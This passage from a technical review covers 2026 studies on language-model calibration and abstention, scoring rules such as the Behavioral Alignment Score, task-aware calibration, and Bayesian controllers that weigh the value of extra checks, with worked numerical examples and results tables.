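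To test whether confidence affects abstention, they shifted the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B in a direction associated with high or low confidence. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time with the strongest push towards high confidence.

GPT-4o's abstentions were not very selective, though. Its accuracy rose only from 63.7% on all questions to 69.1% on those it chose to answer, even though its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90. The results also depended on the prompt's wording. The prompt that told GPT-4o to abstain below a given confidence rarely made Gemma abstain, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention. They left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time.

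The two studies may disagree because they gave models different instructions. Kumaran and colleagues urged caution or stated a threshold, whereas Wang and colleagues stated a penalty and left the model to work out the threshold. Nobody has tested the same models with both kinds of instruction, which would show whether having to calculate the threshold explains the disagreement. Until someone does, it is safer for the user to calculate the threshold and apply it outside the model.

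### Whether stated probabilities could be beliefs

A model might also act on information that its stated probability leaves out. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for this in four medical diagnosis tasks. They asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate chat, they gave it the same evidence and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

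They then asked whether any roughly rational agent could hold the stated probabilities as its real beliefs and still make those decisions. The agent may choose with some randomness and attach any costs to mistakes. They prove that such an agent exists only if two conditions hold:

- Among patients with the same stated probability, the model's decision gives no further information about who is ill.
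- As the stated probability rises, the decisions shift towards those that are better if the patient is ill.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of being ill and diagnoses 20 of them as ill. Half of those 20 turn out to be ill, compared with a quarter of the other 80. The first condition fails because the diagnoses contain information about who is ill that the 30% does not.

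The researchers tested GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. All 16 pairings of model and task failed the first condition. Recalibration didn't help and couldn't have, because it gives every patient with the same stated number the same corrected number. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the second condition.

The failures were often small. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the illness by about 15% on average for Llama and 5% to 6% for the others. In half of the 16 pairings, the improvement was indistinguishable from zero. Stated probabilities were therefore a fair but incomplete summary of what the stronger models based their decisions on.

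A model's decisions also imply a tradeoff between types of error. If it is equally likely to diagnose an illness or rule it out when the probability of illness is 0.2, it is acting as if a missed case were 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as bad as a false alarm. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated such tradeoffs for the same models and tasks in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*. All the models were poor at describing the tradeoffs their own decisions implied, and at adopting different ones when a user specified them. A user who writes "a missed case is ten times worse than a false alarm" in a prompt can't assume that the model will decide accordingly.

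### Filtering answers from outside

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to decide which of Qwen3-14B's answers to show. For a threshold t, a right answer earned 1 − t and a wrong one lost t. Dividing both by 1 − t gives the earlier payoffs with L = t/(1 − t), so the best decisions are the same. The table averages results for t = 0.65 and t = 0.85.

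| Method | TriviaQA, answered | TriviaQA, wrong among answered | TriviaQA, score | NQ-Open, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides, given the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| True-or-false score, uncorrected | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 | −0.229 |
| True-or-false score, Platt scaling | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Trained selector, Platt scaling | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |
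| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

On TriviaQA, Platt scaling turned a loss into a small gain, mainly by withholding most of the answers. At a threshold of 0.85, it let through only two of 2,000 answers. The selector, a version of the model trained to predict which answers are right, let through 20.9% at that threshold because it was better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.852 against 0.779). Using reinforcement learning to train the model itself to abstain gave inconsistent results, with average scores between −0.027 and 0.009.

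Terven and colleagues fitted every correction on TriviaQA. When they tested the methods on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, none beat always abstaining. At a threshold of 0.65, at most 35% of the selector's answers should have been wrong, but 45.7% were. Adjusting for NQ-Open's lower base rate might have helped. The automatic grading had also marked some right answers wrong, but correcting those found in a partial human review raised the selector's score only to −0.004.

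### The Behavioral Alignment Score

Developers who publish a model don't know what mistakes will cost its users. *BAS* therefore introduces the Behavioral Alignment Score, which averages the points earned over all thresholds from 0 to 1. At a threshold t, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t). A model with confidence s answers at every threshold up to s and abstains above it. Adding up its earnings over those thresholds gives

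score = s, if the answer is right,

score = s + ln(1 − s), if it is wrong.

A wrong answer scores −1.40 at a confidence of 0.9 and −3.62 at 0.99. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected score at confidence s is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). This is highest when s = p, so the scoring rule is proper.

In the running example, the original confidences score 0.288. Replacing them all with 0.69 raises the score to 0.327, and instead lowering only the 0.9 to 0.75 raises it to 0.335. The three sets of confidences rank in the same order by Brier score, but ECE is 0 after either change.

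The Behavioral Alignment Score and ECE can also rank real models differently. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B was more accurate than Mistral Small and had a better ECE (0.681 against 0.826), but its score was worse (−2.97 against −1.63), probably because it gave many of its wrong answers a confidence close to 1. The difference between 0.95 and 1 barely affects ECE, but it matters a lot to a user who answers only above 0.95.

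The size of that penalty is partly arbitrary. A wrong answer with a confidence of 1 would score minus infinity, so the researchers cap confidence at 0.9999, where a wrong answer scores −8.21. A cap of 0.999 would give −5.91. For models that often state 100% confidence, the choice of cap strongly affects the score.

The paper describes the Brier score as lacking a basis in decisions, but it has one. Averaging Terven and colleagues' payoffs over the same thresholds gives

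(accuracy − Brier score)/2,

which is 0.234 for the running example. The two scores differ in the stakes they assume. The Behavioral Alignment Score fixes the reward for a right answer at 1 and lets the penalty grow without limit, while Terven and colleagues' reward and penalty always add up to 1.

Isotonic regression raised Llama's score on SimpleQA from −2.97 to 0.024. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.194, Llama's accuracy, would score 0.020, so the correction stopped the large losses but did little to identify which answers to trust.

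### Decisions with more than two options

Many tasks offer more choices than answering or abstaining. Minimum-Bayes-risk decoding chooses the output with the lowest expected loss under the model's probabilities. It works well only if those probabilities are right, so *Task-Aware Calibration* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) calibrates them first. It converts each sampled text into the outcome that matters for the task, such as a rating, and calibrates the probabilities of those outcomes rather than the probability of every possible text.

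Suppose a model rates a reply from 0 to 4, and the loss is the distance from the true rating. Out of 20 samples, 12 give a rating of 4, six give 3 and two give 2. The user also has past cases where the samples were distributed this way, and knows the true ratings. (The numbers are invented.)

| Rating | Share of samples | Share of true ratings in past cases | Expected loss, from samples | Expected loss, from past cases |
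|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.50 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.05 |

The best rating is 4 based on the samples but 3 based on the past cases, and choosing 3 instead of 4 lowers the expected loss from 1.05 to 0.75. Tomov and colleagues call the average reduction over all cases the task calibration error. If the past ratings had been 4 in 55% of cases, 3 in 30% and 2 in 15%, the samples would still be miscalibrated, but 4 would be the best rating based on both the samples and the past cases, so the reduction would be zero.

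Few past cases will have exactly the same distribution of samples, so in practice the researchers fit a multi-outcome version of Platt scaling. With Gemma 3 12B, this reduced the average error from 0.90 to 0.79 for rating the correctness of replies and from 1.01 to 0.65 for rating the similarity of two sentences. In the correctness test, the corrected method never chose the top rating, because no pattern in the samples identified the replies that deserved it.

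They also tested a threshold of 0.25 for deciding whether to answer or abstain. With the fitted correction, a model answered only when its original probability was above about 0.7. On SimpleQA, this brought three of the four models to a score of about 0, which is the score for always abstaining.

If the model's outcome probabilities are exactly calibrated, no other rule that uses only those probabilities has a lower average loss. This doesn't guarantee a better decision in any particular case, and a rule that uses other information, such as the model's internal state, could do better.

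### Bayesian inference outside the model

A system that directs several models and tools has more decisions to make, including which one to use next and when to stop. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that Bayesian inference belongs in this controlling layer and not inside the language model. They give several reasons:

- Bayesian inference over a large model's parameters is very expensive and has not yet produced a major improvement in training.
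- Token probabilities describe uncertainty about words, while the controller needs to know about the task, such as whether a program works.
- Language models don't reliably update as Bayes' rule requires, as Chlon and colleagues' work on the order of evidence suggests.
- The costs of errors, delays and tool calls arise in the system as a whole, so a controller would have to weigh them even if the model were perfectly Bayesian.

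In one of their examples, a system writes a program and needs the probability that it will pass its tests. The controller starts with a prior. Each message from a model or tool then updates it:

new probability ∝ old probability × P(message | outcome)^α.

The likelihoods come from past tasks with known outcomes. The exponent α tempers the evidence, and each source gets its own α based on how well it predicted past outcomes. (The suggested formula uses a source's total log loss, which grows every time the controller consults it. An average would avoid penalising popular sources.)

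### When more evidence is worth its cost

The controller should gather more evidence only when its value exceeds its cost:

value of information = expected payoff of deciding after the result − payoff of the best decision now.

Suppose an answer has a 0.8 probability of being right and the penalty for a wrong answer is 9. The threshold for answering is 0.9, so the system should abstain for now, which earns 0. Suppose also that a checking tool passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. A pass multiplies the odds by 4.75, from 4 to 19, and raises the probability to 0.95. Answering then earns an expected 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points. The answer passes with probability 0.8, and the system abstains if it fails, so the check is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 points. The controller should use the tool if the deduction for using it is less than 0.4 points.

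The same check is worth only about 0.02 if the probability is already 0.99, because the check rarely changes the system's decision to answer. At a probability of 0.3, the check is worth nothing by itself, since a pass raises the probability only to 0.67, which is still below the threshold. Passing two independent checks would raise it to 0.906, just above the threshold. A controller that evaluates only one step ahead would miss the value of running both checks, but calculating the value of every possible sequence of checks is usually impractical. Papamarkou and colleagues accept one-step calculations or learned estimates as approximations.

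The value also depends on the likelihoods being right. Suppose the checker is another copy of the same model and passes 80% of wrong answers because it has the same misconceptions. A pass then raises the probability that the answer is right only from 0.80 to 0.83. A controller still using a 20% pass rate for wrong answers would answer and lose an average of 0.74 points each time. Papamarkou and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend tempering, pooling related evidence and referring doubtful cases to a person.

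### Where the priors, costs and outcomes come from

One objection is that a capable model with a good prompt can direct the other models and tools without an explicit controller. Papamarkou and colleagues agree that this works well for short, low-stakes tasks, and that there is little evidence that it fails for lack of explicit probabilities. They expect a Bayesian controller to matter more as tasks get longer and mistakes more serious, but they propose designs without testing them in experiments. LEAP's and Murphy's forecasting tests of explicit updating gave mixed results.

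Someone also has to supply the controller's priors, which Papamarkou and colleagues suggest taking from historical frequencies or expert judgement. An unusual task may have no such history, and in the OpenEstimate tests the models' own priors were only about as informative as five observations.

How heavily to penalise a wrong answer is a matter of judgement. Papamarkou and colleagues propose giving users a simple control, such as a confidence threshold or a cost scale, and letting the system learn from feedback. But small changes in that control can reverse a decision. If an answer has a 0.8 probability of being correct, the system should give it when the user sets the penalty at 3 but withhold it when the penalty is 5.

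Outcome data may be the hardest to get. Programs are a favorable case because tests quickly show whether they work. Papamarkou and colleagues also describe a system in which several models debate a policy question, where it could take years to learn which option was best. Until then, the controller can't learn its likelihoods from such questions or check whether its probabilities are calibrated.
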